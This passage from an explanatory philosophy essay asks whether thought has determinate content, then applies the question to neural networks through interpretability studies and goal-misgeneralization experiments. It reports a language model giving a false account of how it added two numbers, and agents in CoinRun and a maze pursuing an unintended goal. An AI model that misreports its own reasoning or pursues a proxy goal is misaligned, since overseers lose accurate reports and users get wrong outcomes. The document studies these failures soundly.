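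Fürst examines a related argument that Horgan published in 2013. It begins with John Searle's *Chinese room*, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Horgan then changes the story in stages. First, a device attached to the man's brain takes over the rule-following and makes him spontaneously decide to put certain symbols in a box. By the last stage, he has left the room and lives among Chinese speakers. The device monitors his senses, beliefs and desires, and prompts him to speak and act appropriately. It also gives him every image and emotion a Chinese speaker would have in his place, and prevents him from feeling puzzled. He can't learn the language because he remembers nothing from more than thirty seconds ago.

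Everyone takes the man for a fluent speaker, but Horgan finds it obvious that the man understands no Chinese. Since the man has a fluent speaker's behaviour and sensory experiences, Horgan concludes that he must lack a non-sensory experience of understanding. This missing experience can't be just a general feeling of "getting it", because the man lacks the particular thoughts that a Chinese speaker would have.

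Fürst replies that the story doesn't settle the dispute even if we can coherently conceive of it. Philosophers disagree about how sensory phenomenology is related to concepts, so they disagree about what it means for the man to have all of a Chinese speaker's sensory experiences. Fürst argues that someone who rejects a special phenomenology of thinking can explain just as well as Horgan why the story is conceivable.

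Fürst also notes that the man matches a Chinese speaker only in his bodily behaviour. Horgan doesn't count the device as part of the man's mind, so the man's own inner states don't do what a speaker's do, which may be why he seems not to understand. But in Elmer's population, each person's own brain does everything ours do. So even if the man understands nothing, it doesn't follow that the same is true of Elmer.

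### Does content depend only on sensory and functional facts?

Pautz also concludes from the duplicates that two populations can't differ in what they think without differing in some sensory or functional respect. He calls this *sensory-functional supervenience*. Alice and Twin Alice think about different Bobs, but they are not a counterexample. Their causal histories also differ, and the functional facts include people's links with their surroundings.

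He argues that all the evidence about determinacy is the same in both populations. Elmer focuses on the whole rabbit in both, resists Quine's suggestion, and uses his sentences in the same way. People in both populations have also had the same experiences of counting. So we should conclude that the duplicates' thoughts about rabbits and sums are exactly as determinate as ours, which means ours don't need cognitive phenomenology to be determinate.

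This assumes that we have no first-person evidence beyond what Elmer has. A defender of cognitive phenomenology will say that we do, and that the example removes it by stipulation. The argument is therefore more persuasive to someone who has looked for the feel of thinking and not found it.

Even if Pautz is right that the other population's thoughts are "exactly as determinate as ours", both populations' thoughts could be indeterminate. Supervenience would hold in that case too. Pautz thinks both populations' thoughts are determinate, so he rejects the experience premise. Quine would say that neither population's are, so he would reject the determinacy premise.

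### Can anyone deny that thoughts have determinate contents?

Pautz asks how introspection could make anyone certain about such a theoretical and disputed question. Horgan and Graham could fairly reply that philosophers have disputed many obvious things, including whether anything moves. But although it seems obvious that we think about rabbits, we need an argument to conclude that some fact excludes every rival interpretation, and most people have never considered the rivals.

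Another argument for the premise is that Quine's puzzle needs two different contents. If thinking of rabbits were the same as thinking of undetached rabbit parts, nothing would be indeterminate. It doesn't follow that anyone who understands the puzzle can already think determinately of each, because the puzzle requires only that the two contents differ, not that each of our expressions has a single correct interpretation. In the small world of the cat, the cherry and the mat, "Felix" and "Ruby" refer to different things both before and after the shuffle, so a speaker of that language can truly say that Felix isn't Ruby even if nothing settles which interpretation is right.

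A similar worry arises about Kripke's sceptic, who has to state the problem in words. In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) explains that to set up the problem we must assume that our present language has determinate meanings and that we know them. That is why Kripke's sceptic begins with past meanings and only later extends the doubt to the present. The sceptic may assume this in order to refute it, just as mathematicians assume that the square root of 2 is a fraction and derive a contradiction. But Boghossian remarks that Kripke's conclusion "looks to be self-refuting". If no one has ever meant anything by any word, then the sentence "No one has ever meant anything by any word" doesn't mean anything either.

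Boghossian had developed this charge in an earlier paper, "The Status of Content". A simple version appears in Littlejohn (2009), in *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers. A sentence's *truth condition* is how things would have to be for it to be true. Suppose a sceptic holds that nothing has a truth condition, and therefore says:

All sentences of the form "S has truth condition p" are false.

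A false sentence says that things are a certain way when they aren't, so it must have a truth condition. By calling sentences false, the sceptic therefore implies that they have truth conditions, which the sceptic denied.

The sceptic might say instead that sentences about content don't state facts, and so are neither true nor false. Boghossian argues that this fails too. On a thin, or *deflationary*, conception of truth, any meaningful declarative sentence can be true or false, and sentences about content are meaningful and declarative. On a more substantial conception, truth is a real property, so whether a sentence has it is a factual matter. But whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so what it means must also be a factual matter.

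The sceptic can object that the argument uses the notions the sceptic wants to abandon. Paul Churchland compared a similar argument to one that might be given by a *vitalist*, someone who thinks that living things contain a special vital spirit. The vitalist says that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists must have none, and must therefore be dead, so nobody can sensibly deny it. This assumes that life requires vital spirit. Likewise, someone who rejects truth conditions won't call the rejected sentences false in a sense that requires truth conditions. But they need to explain what they are doing when they reject a sentence, which is hard to do without mentioning what the sentence means.

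The argument is aimed at people who deny that there is any content, but the determinacy premise makes the stronger claim that content is determinate. Quine can allow that his own sentences have several acceptable interpretations, because his thesis might be true on all of them, just as systematically shuffling what words refer to leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged. So a Quinean can say something true without claiming that their own words are determinate.

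Boghossian's 2015 conclusion is weaker than Kripke's. He argues that if purely natural facts (physical and functional facts, described without reference to meaning) determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. A reader can accept this and conclude either that meaning is indeterminate or that something other than natural facts helps to determine it. Graham, Horgan and Tienson need the determinacy premise to rule out the first option, and Boghossian's argument doesn't supply that premise.

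### What Quine denied

Hossein Khani distinguishes stimulus meaning from fine-grained meaning, which is whatever makes two expressions differ in meaning when their stimulus meanings are the same. Quine accepts the first and denies that there are facts about the second. So he agrees that "Rabbit" and "Bus" differ in meaning, because different stimulations prompt people to assent to them. He rejects only the supposed further difference between "Rabbit" and "Undetached rabbit part", which have the same stimulus meaning.

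Hans-Johann Glock objects that this is no longer meaning as people commonly understand it. Hossein Khani answers that Quine never claimed it was, and that Quine described his target as "an ill-conceived notion within traditional semantics". Quine rejects the notion on physicalist grounds. If nothing can change without some "redistribution of microphysical states", a difference in meaning requires a physical difference. Quine thinks the relevant physical facts, which are facts about behaviour, don't distinguish between the rival translations. He later called the indeterminacy of translation a "conjecture".

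Horgan and Quine therefore agree that the physical facts leave content open. Each keeps the claim he finds more certain, which for Quine is that there are no further facts and for Horgan is that we determinately mean rabbits. Neither can use the point they agree on as evidence against the other.

### Thermometers and vending machines

Donald Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate but thought it no more troubling than the choice between temperature scales. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit. There is no fact about which number is the water's real temperature, but the temperature itself is real, and the formula F = 9C/5 + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Davidson thought we use our own sentences to keep track of other people's thoughts much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. On his view, if two ways of assigning sentences preserve all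 the same patterns in what a person says and does, they record the same facts.

This makes indeterminacy easier to accept in other people, but it is less convincing in our own case. Water is not aware of the number we assign to it, whereas Searle would say that a thinker knows which content they have in mind. But Elmer's duplicate would also claim to know this. So the objection to Davidson depends on whether we are aware of a content that excludes its rivals, or only share the duplicate's conviction.

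Daniel Dennett's example is a drinks machine called the *two-bitser*, which an American manufacturer builds to accept US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a certain state, Q, and releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and we say that the machine has made a mistake. Panama's quarter-balboa coins would have the same effect, and in the United States that would also be a mistake.

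Suppose that a Panamanian company buys the machine because it reliably accepts quarter-balboas, and installs it in Panama. After a while, it seems right to say that Q means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and that Q is mistaken when a US quarter causes it. Nothing inside the machine has changed, only the job people have given it, and there may be no exact moment when the old job ended and the new one began. Dennett thinks there may be no answer to the question of what Q *really* meant on the day the machine arrived.

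Dennett rejects the natural reply that the machine's states have only derived content, which comes from the people who use it, while our thoughts have content of their own. He thinks natural selection gave our brains their functions, much as engineers and owners gave the machine its function, and that our thoughts have no deeper or more exact meaning than these functions allow.

The example makes it plausible that a state can have a useful content without having an exact one. It shows that our thoughts are like this only if their contents also come from functions, which defenders of phenomenal intentionality deny. Dennett could point out that adding a loudspeaker that announces "I mean quarters" wouldn't make the machine's content exact. A defender would agree, because the machine has no experience behind the announcement, but a defender who gives that answer has to find something in experience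 that distinguishes the two contents.

### Determinate near the senses

Perhaps the premise is true of only some thoughts. On a milder position, simple perceptual beliefs are determinate but beliefs about electrons or arithmetic are not. This view avoids the self-refutation argument because it leaves many beliefs with determinate content. It also fits the fact that shape and colour seem present to us in a way that the values of plus for enormous numbers are not.

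It isn't clear whether thoughts about rabbits have determinate content on this view. "That is round" is close to the senses, but when something looks furry and brown, a rabbit and attached rabbit parts can both be there. A defender of the view might use White's account of attention and grouping to argue that thoughts about rabbits are determinate.

The indeterminacy would also be hard to confine to a few terms. Boghossian notes that if a language's basic terms have indeterminate meanings, so does every term defined using them. Suppose we define multiplication as repeated addition. If "add" meant Kripke's original quus, eight eights would still make 64, because the last step would add 8 to 56, and both are below 57. But nine eights would make 5, because the last step would add 8 to 64, which is above 57. Multiplication would then give a wrong answer even for numbers as small as 9 and 8. The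 same problem would affect averages, areas and prime numbers.

The view also makes it harder to appeal to what seems obvious. Most people are as sure that they mean plus as they are that they see something round. If they are wrong about plus, this kind of confidence can be misplaced, so it is weaker evidence that their perceptual beliefs are determinate.

### How well does introspection work?

Horgan himself argued, in a 2007 paper on the experience of acting, that introspection alone can't reliably answer certain philosophical questions about the content that phenomenal character gives our experiences. When you raise your hand, for example, it seems to you that the action is up to you. It is hard to tell by introspection whether this experience could be accurate if earlier events had determined that you would raise your hand. Horgan still thinks the experience has a definite content.

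Horgan can distrust introspection about whether an experience of acting excludes determinism and still say that determinacy is obvious, because introspection might answer some questions easily and others not at all. You can tell that you have a headache without being able to say exactly where it starts. But whether an experience of acting excludes determinism and whether a thought excludes rabbit parts are both questions about what it would take for an experience to be accurate. Horgan therefore needs a reason to trust introspection about the second when he doesn't trust it about the first.

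Psychologists have found that people can be confidently wrong about their own minds. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They tended to prefer the pairs on the right, but they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that position had made any difference. Language models can also produce mistaken accounts of how they reached an answer.

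The shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair, not about which pair they preferred. So the study doesn't show that people are wrong about what they are thinking. It is more relevant to the claim that a thought has its content *because* of how it feels, since that is also a claim about why something is so, and feeling sure of it is weak evidence that it is true.

Russell Hurlburt has studied the contents of people's experience more directly. His participants carry a beeper that goes off at random moments. They note whatever was in their experience just before the beep, and an interviewer later questions them about it in detail. Some of them report what Hurlburt calls *unsymbolized thinking*, a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. Someone might report wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, without saying anything inwardly or picturing either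 vehicle.

If these reports are accurate, they support Horgan and Tienson's claim that many conscious thoughts involve no words. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who wrote a book with Hurlburt about whether to believe such reports, is much more sceptical. People may forget a faint image or a few inner words before they can write anything down, and an interviewer's questions may influence what they seem to remember. On Carruthers's view, a participant might also use the circumstances to infer what they must have been thinking, so quickly that the thought seems to have been part of their experience.

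The contents in the reports are also less similar than those in Quine's puzzle. A car and a pickup truck look different and have different uses, so a person could know which one they were wondering about without being able to feel the difference between a car and its undetached parts.

Hurlburt's participants also differ a great deal, and some never report a thought without words or images. Pautz suggests that if the feel of thinking is a separate kind of experience, there might be real people who lack it, just as there are people who can see but can't hear. These participants may not be such people, since they might have the feel only when they are also thinking in words or images. But nothing they say or do suggests that they are less clear than the others about whether they mean rabbits.

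## A language model adds 36 and 59

People's reports about their own thoughts are hard to check, because nobody can follow a thought through a human brain step by step. Researchers can come closer with a *language model*, a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59.

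### Rough size and last digit

Inside the model there are only long lists of numbers, which change from one layer to the next. To make sense of them, the Anthropic team trained a second network to imitate part of the first using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at once. They labeled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For arithmetic, they also ran 10,000 sums, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted which sums activated each feature.

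They found that the model works on the size of the answer and on its last digit at the same time:

| Path | What activates the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the only one close to 92 is 95. Neither path carries a digit. The last-digit path resembles the table of one-digit sums that many people know by heart, but schools don't usually teach children to combine those sums with an estimate.

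To test this account, the team suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they instead suppressed the features for the final 9 in 59, it answered 91. By the same reasoning it should have answered 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the account is a simplification.

When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active in that conversation as in the plain sum. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings by quality, the model gave a plausible account of a process that hadn't taken place. It may still have been adding, since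 a person can add by carrying or by estimating.

The second network only approximates the first, and the team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the texts they tried. The labels are the researchers' own interpretations, so they can't determine the features' content.

### Addition or quaddition?

The model's answer of 95 rules out Kripke's original quus, which differs from addition when either number is 57 or more. But a version that differs only from 100 onward fits the correct answers to all 10,000 sums. Correct answers to larger sums would rule that version out, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text, so some numbers are too long to ask it about. As with people, some version of quus will therefore always agree with addition on every sum anyone could ask.

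How the model works is better evidence of which function it computes than its answers are. An ordinary adding circuit treats every column of digits alike. The last-digit path has some of this generality, since 6 and 9 give a final 5 however many digits come before them. The rough-size path has less, because a feature for numbers near 60 doesn't determine what a feature for numbers near six million would do. The team describes no check on whether a number has passed some threshold, so it would be perverse to say that the model is quadding, but they also describe no rule that covers every number.

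A model may also get long sums wrong. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues warn in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) against concluding from such failures that a model lacks an ability. They use Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, what a system's internal resources equip it to do, and *performance*, what it actually does. For example, a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may have received the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. This is a good reason not to infer too much from a mistake, but it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic. We can call a wrong sum a lapse in performance only if we already take the competence to be for plus, which was the difficulty with the man who always forgets to carry.

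The problem of infinity doesn't arise in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do sums of this kind. It first memorised examples, but later developed a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. There are only finitely many pairs of numbers, so researchers can check them all and rule out every quus-N. However, this doesn't show that the network's states represent numbers rather than positions on a circle.

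### What a feature represents

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 is also active in texts without a plus sign. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. The latest period began at minute 6, so the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

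So the feature isn't just a response to the characters "36+59", as a frog's state might be just a response to a pattern of light. But it could still represent several things:

- The numbers to add end in 6 and 9.
- Their sum ends in 5.
- The next piece of text will probably end in 5.

Another example is evidence that such features aren't only about the next piece of text. When the model works out (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9". But when the context shows a further step, other features use the 9 to reach 27. The first two candidates are harder to separate, because whenever the first is true, the second is too.

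A teleosemanticist would ask what the feature is for. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's connections in directions that improve its predictions, so a feature may exist because of what it contributed earlier in training, much as hearts exist because they pumped blood. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training meets the teleosemantic requirement that a selective process produce a representation. Unlike evolution, which selects among many organisms, training changes a single network repeatedly. But Dretske thought that learning within a single animal's life could give its states functions, and training seems similar enough to that kind of learning.

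If training gives the model's features functions, those functions are probably no more exact than the frog's. Training rewarded the model for predicting text in which the correct last digit of a sum almost always matched the one people wrote down, so it isn't clear which of these the feature has the function of representing. The text was also finite, so no step in training favoured plus over every quus-N.

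### One small network, thousands of explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out which algorithm a network uses, gives a single answer. It uses networks so small that every connection can be inspected. This rules out a hope we might have with a brain, that undiscovered facts about its wiring would settle what it is doing.

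One network had two inner layers of three units each. It computed a function called XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Researchers look for an explanation of such a network in two main ways:

- **Find the part, then interpret it.** Méloux and colleagues searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest. They found 85. They then interpreted the units of each circuit as simple logical steps, such as "and" and "or", and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that fitted the units' activity.
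- **Choose an algorithm, then look for it.** They tried two different algorithms for XOR and found both, with 159 ways of matching them to the network. In every one of these, changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

As the networks' inner layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number. The team also trained a larger network on handwritten 0s and 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. The team accepts that large language models may be different, but thinks anyone who claims this should show why the problem disappears. Networks can also be described in terms other than circuits. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*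 (2026), researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that move between a limited number of states.

All these explanations agree that the network computes XOR and disagree only about how. The question about plus and quus is which function someone means, so this result doesn't supply a new example of quus. But the team also made a decision that does affect which function the network computes. To avoid counting trivial variations, they ignored explanations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1. Swapping them throughout, for the inputs as well as the output, turns XOR into a different function:

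| Inputs | Output | Inputs after the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The network now gives 1 when its inputs are the same instead of when they differ. For the team's purposes, this is only a choice of labels. But someone who wants to know what the network's states represent faces a smaller version of the problem in the cat and cherry example, because the same states fit more than one interpretation.

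Quine's linguist could hope to learn more by looking inside the speaker's head, but Méloux and colleagues could already see all of the network's wiring. One explanation could still be the right one, because the tests may be too weak to single it out. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and not just the useful ones. They doubt that simplicity would be enough, since rejecting an explanation because it involves one extra unit seems arbitrary.

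### If the model has no experience

The determinacy argument was about people, but it has a consequence for networks:

1. A state has a determinate content of its own only if experience fixes that content.
2. The model has no experience.
3. So none of the model's states has a determinate content of its own.

The conclusion allows that the model's states have indeterminate contents, as the frog's do on Bergman's view. It also allows that 95 is the right answer and that "95" means something to the people who read it. The moderate phenomenal intentionality theory makes an exception for merely possible creatures, but it doesn't apply here because the model is actual.

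Philosophers dispute both premises. The first depends on the determinacy argument and has the same weaknesses. The second is a separate question that the determinacy argument doesn't answer. According to *I, Large Language Model* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA, people's views on whether language models could be conscious depend on their starting philosophical position. The post also notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said in interviews that language models are already conscious. Anyone who shares Pitt's agnosticism about experience and the brain has little reason to be sure that another kind of network has no experience.

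Even if the second premise were false, the conclusion might still be true. Graham, Horgan and Tienson think that determinate thought needs the special feel of thinking, so on their view a model that had only sensations would still lack it. Krzanowski, in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, uses the example of copying hieroglyphs to argue that a conscious being can pursue a goal with symbols without meaning anything by them.

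### Can an unconscious state get content in another way?

People also have states that are not conscious, such as the processes that work out a sum before the answer comes to mind. Philosophers who trace content to experience disagree about whether these states have content, and their answers have different consequences for the model.

Searle answers with the *connection principle*, on which an unconscious state has content only if it is a disposition to have conscious states. He argues that every intentional state represents its object in a particular way, for example a number as 95 or as five less than 100. He thinks that facts about neurons alone don't determine which way, and the same would presumably be true of the numbers inside a model. On this view, if the model can't have conscious states, its states have no content at all, which is a stronger conclusion than the one above.

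Searle has to count only conscious states in the same subject, because the model's answer causes a reader to think consciously of 95, and a printed table of sums would do the same. It is also unclear when a state counts as potentially conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that Searle cannot explain this in a way that is both plausible and strong enough to rule out the unconscious states that cognitive scientists talk about. Suppose engineers could add a component that made some of a model's states conscious. If that made the original model's states potentially conscious, so might the states of a great many other things be. If it didn't, Searle would need to explain why a deeply repressed belief is potentially conscious, since making it conscious would also require a change in the person.

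Pitt has a more basic objection to Searle's claim that an unconscious state has content because it can cause a conscious state that has content. Being able to cause something with a property isn't the same as having the property. For example, an unlit match can be used to start a fire, but it isn't hot.

Kriegel's *interpretivism* makes it easier for the model's states to have content. On this view, an unconscious state has a content if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The interpreter, who need not exist, is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world except the facts about derived content. The content ultimately comes from the conscious thoughts such an interpreter would have, so the model's states can have content even if the model could never be conscious.

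Kriegel can therefore use simplicity against quus-N. Kripke's sceptic treated simplicity as a guide only to facts that already exist. On Kriegel's view, the interpreter's choice helps make it a fact that the model is adding, so simplicity can help create that fact. This works only if all ideal interpreters would choose plus. Pitt objects that there may be endlessly many possible interpretations of any unconscious state, in which case the state would have endlessly many contents or there would be no fact about which interpretation is correct. The small XOR network illustrates this worry, at least for steps within an algorithm, because thousands of explanations of it passed the same tests.

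Pitt also thinks that being interpretable as thinking something doesn't amount to thinking it, just as being interpretable as in pain doesn't amount to being in pain. That comparison assumes that content, like pain, is intrinsic. But some properties depend on how others would react, as when a joke is funny partly because it would make people laugh. Kriegel can say that derived content is such a property, although the model's content would then be unlike the content of our conscious thoughts.

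In one of several proposals that Horgan and Graham consider, as Pitt reports, a person's conscious states are "anchor points" for interpreting the unconscious states connected with them. An unconscious step in a sum could then be about plus because it leads to conscious thoughts about plus. The proposal requires that only one interpretation fit the whole network, and Horgan and Graham recognise that this is a problem. If the model has no conscious states, it has no anchor points. In another of their proposals, unconscious states carry and process information, and we can describe them *as if* they had determinate contents. As-if content seems to be the most the model could have, and Pitt denies that it is content.

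Strawson once allowed that some unconscious states have content, but only in beings that have experiences. He later suggested that an unconscious state might get determinate content from its history, if conscious thinking helped form the dispositions behind it. A language model learned from text that people wrote while thinking consciously about sums and other things, so if that history were enough, the model's states could have content too. But Strawson's restriction to experiencing beings rules this out, and Pitt asks how being caused by a contentful state could give another state content.

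| | What could give an unconscious state content | The model's state for 95, if the model has no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | A disposition to have conscious states | No content |
| Kriegel | An ideal interpreter's disposition to ascribe it | Whatever ideal interpreters would ascribe |
| Horgan and Graham | Connections with conscious states | At most an indeterminate content |
| Strawson | A history of conscious thought, in a being with experiences | No content |
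| Pitt | Nothing, unless it has phenomenal character | No content |
| Mendelovici | Nothing, unless it has phenomenal character | No genuine content, but perhaps derived representation |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks in the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mendelovici and also Graham, Horgan and Tienson stress that everyone agrees about what unconscious states do and that it can be useful to treat them as representing things. The two sides disagree about whether this is really intentionality. If the first premise of the argument about networks is true, only experience can give the model a determinate content *of its own*. Whether it can have a determinate content in some other way depends mainly on whether a view like Kriegel's can single out one interpretation.

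### Borrowing content from people

The model's words raise a different question from its internal states, because people already use the same words. Steffen Koch argues that the names a model produces refer through chains of communication that lead back to the people who wrote its training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this account, but argues that the model's sentences can still be true or false, and appeals to its designers' intentions to explain how. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) also considers whether models use words meaningfully or only produce plausible text.

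If people who write "+" determinately mean plus, then "36+59" is a request for a sum, and "95" is the correct answer. The model doesn't need to mean anything for this to be true, just as a pocket calculator doesn't. What people mean would also settle the correct answer for numbers too long for the model to process. But the model's answers get their meaning from people, so if there is no fact about whether people mean plus or quus-N, there is no such fact about the model's answers either.

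Borrowing also does much less to give the features inside the model a determinate content. No community uses the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and nobody meant anything by it before the researchers found it. The designers wanted correct answers, but they didn't design the two paths the way an engineer designs the parts of a calculator. The people whose meanings the model borrows may also disagree. Dennett's vending machine came to accept quarter-balboas because its owners put it to a new use. Similarly, if a model moved to a community that used "+" for some other function, its answers could come to mean something else, or be wrong, with no change inside the network.

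Pitt rejects even this, because he thinks only experiences have meaning. On his view, a reader's experience of the marks "95" has meaning, but the marks themselves do not.

### Content without experience

Many philosophers reject the idea that content depends on experience, and some of them think language models already have states with content. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions taken from existing theories of representation. A representation should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and come from a selective process.

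Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could identify from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. That program might have computed the position itself from a record of the moves, so the researchers also edited the activity that seemed to represent a square. The model's next moves changed accordingly.

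This is good evidence that the model has states that track the board and guide its moves, but weaker evidence that those states have determinate content. Editing a state that tracks a black disc also edits a state that tracks undetached disc parts, and each of the five conditions seems to fit both contents. Goldstein and Levinstein also focus on theories that explain representation in physical terms, and say it is hard to know whether an AI could have the phenomenal properties that Graham, Horgan and Tienson appeal to. Their case therefore supports content in language models if one of the physical theories is right. The insufficiency premise denies that any of them is, at least for determinate content.

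Grzankowski and colleagues are more cautious. They think we can ascribe beliefs and desires to a model in the undemanding sense in which we say a dog believes its dinner is ready, but that we should be much more careful about ascribing consciousness. Someone who accepts the first premise of the argument about networks could also accept that models have such beliefs, as long as the beliefs didn't need determinate contents.

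In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents, and that we should start from observations such as that ChatGPT understands when we ask it for the capital of France. They also raise the possibility that a model could have *alien content*, which we couldn't have. If the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 has an alien content, it represents one definite thing and the researchers' label is wrong, whereas if its content is indeterminate, several labels are equally good. It would be hard to tell which is the case, because no human description would fit perfectly either way. Pautz's complaint about contents that nobody can even roughly describe also applies to alien content, since we would need some reason to think it exists.

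In his 2025 work on *propositional interpretability*, David Chalmers proposes that we go beyond mapping an AI system's features and explain what it does in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, ideally keeping a running log of them. For the sum, such a log might record that the model believes that 36 plus 59 is 95. To write that entry, we would need a theory of content as well as better tools. A rival log could record that the model believes that 36 quus-N 59 is 95, and if N is large enough, we would predict the same answer from both logs for every sum that anyone could give the model.

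## Coins, truth and proofs: would indeterminate content matter in practice?

An engineer could use either of those logs, because both always lead to the same predictions. Other uncertainties about content are more serious. If the makers of a hospital robot don't know whether it has learned to fetch the insulin or to fetch whatever is on the top shelf, a patient may get the wrong drug.

We can tell the harmless cases from the serious ones by asking whether two systems that differ only in which candidate content they have would act differently in some situation. The situation must be one the system could really be in, which excludes sums too long to read. The interpreter may also adjust the rest of the interpretation to fit, as Quine's linguist did with "blik".

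| Candidate contents | Where behaviour would differ |
|---|---|
| The coin, or the right-hand end of the level | A level with the coin somewhere else |
| True, or widely believed | A popular falsehood |
| Plus, or Kripke's original quus | 68 + 57 |
| Plus, or quus-N | Nowhere the system could reach |
| Rabbits, or undetached rabbit parts | Nowhere |

Two contents could fail this test and still be different. It shows only whether the difference could ever affect what the system does.

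### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it. They rewarded the network with 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the level, and gave it no points for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so a network that only headed right would have scored as well as one that looked for coins.

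The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent's abilities carry over to new levels while it pursues the wrong goal.

Counting only the coins collected could have hidden the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right and didn't go back.

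An interpreter could still insist that the agent wants the coin and falsely believes that the coin is by the wall. A similar adjustment protects the translation "undetached rabbit parts" from refutation, but here it leads to a new prediction, that the agent will stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. One could reply that the agent expects the coin to be even further right, but that claim can be tested too.

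The experiment also makes it less clear that the agent has a single goal. Its network had one part that chose actions and another, the *critic*, that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and seeing the coin made no discernible difference to it. So the part that chose actions seemed to aim for the right, while the critic seemed to value the wall. In another experiment, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of the trials they counted. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, but the trained network already favoured colour before the test, although the team had no evidence of this yet.

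Langosco and colleagues compare their problem to working out an agent's goal from its behaviour, where researchers distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Some goals differ without changing the best course of action, as when every reward is doubled. Others call for different actions in some situation that the agent hasn't yet met. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end differ in this second way, so varying the training can help. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

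Training can fail to correct a wrong goal if too few levels distinguish it from the right one, and we can calculate how few is too few. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training guarantees only an average score within ε of the best possible, it may settle on the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a result of this kind and tested it with a simulated mouse looking for cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese, unless about a tenth of the training levels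 had the cheese elsewhere.

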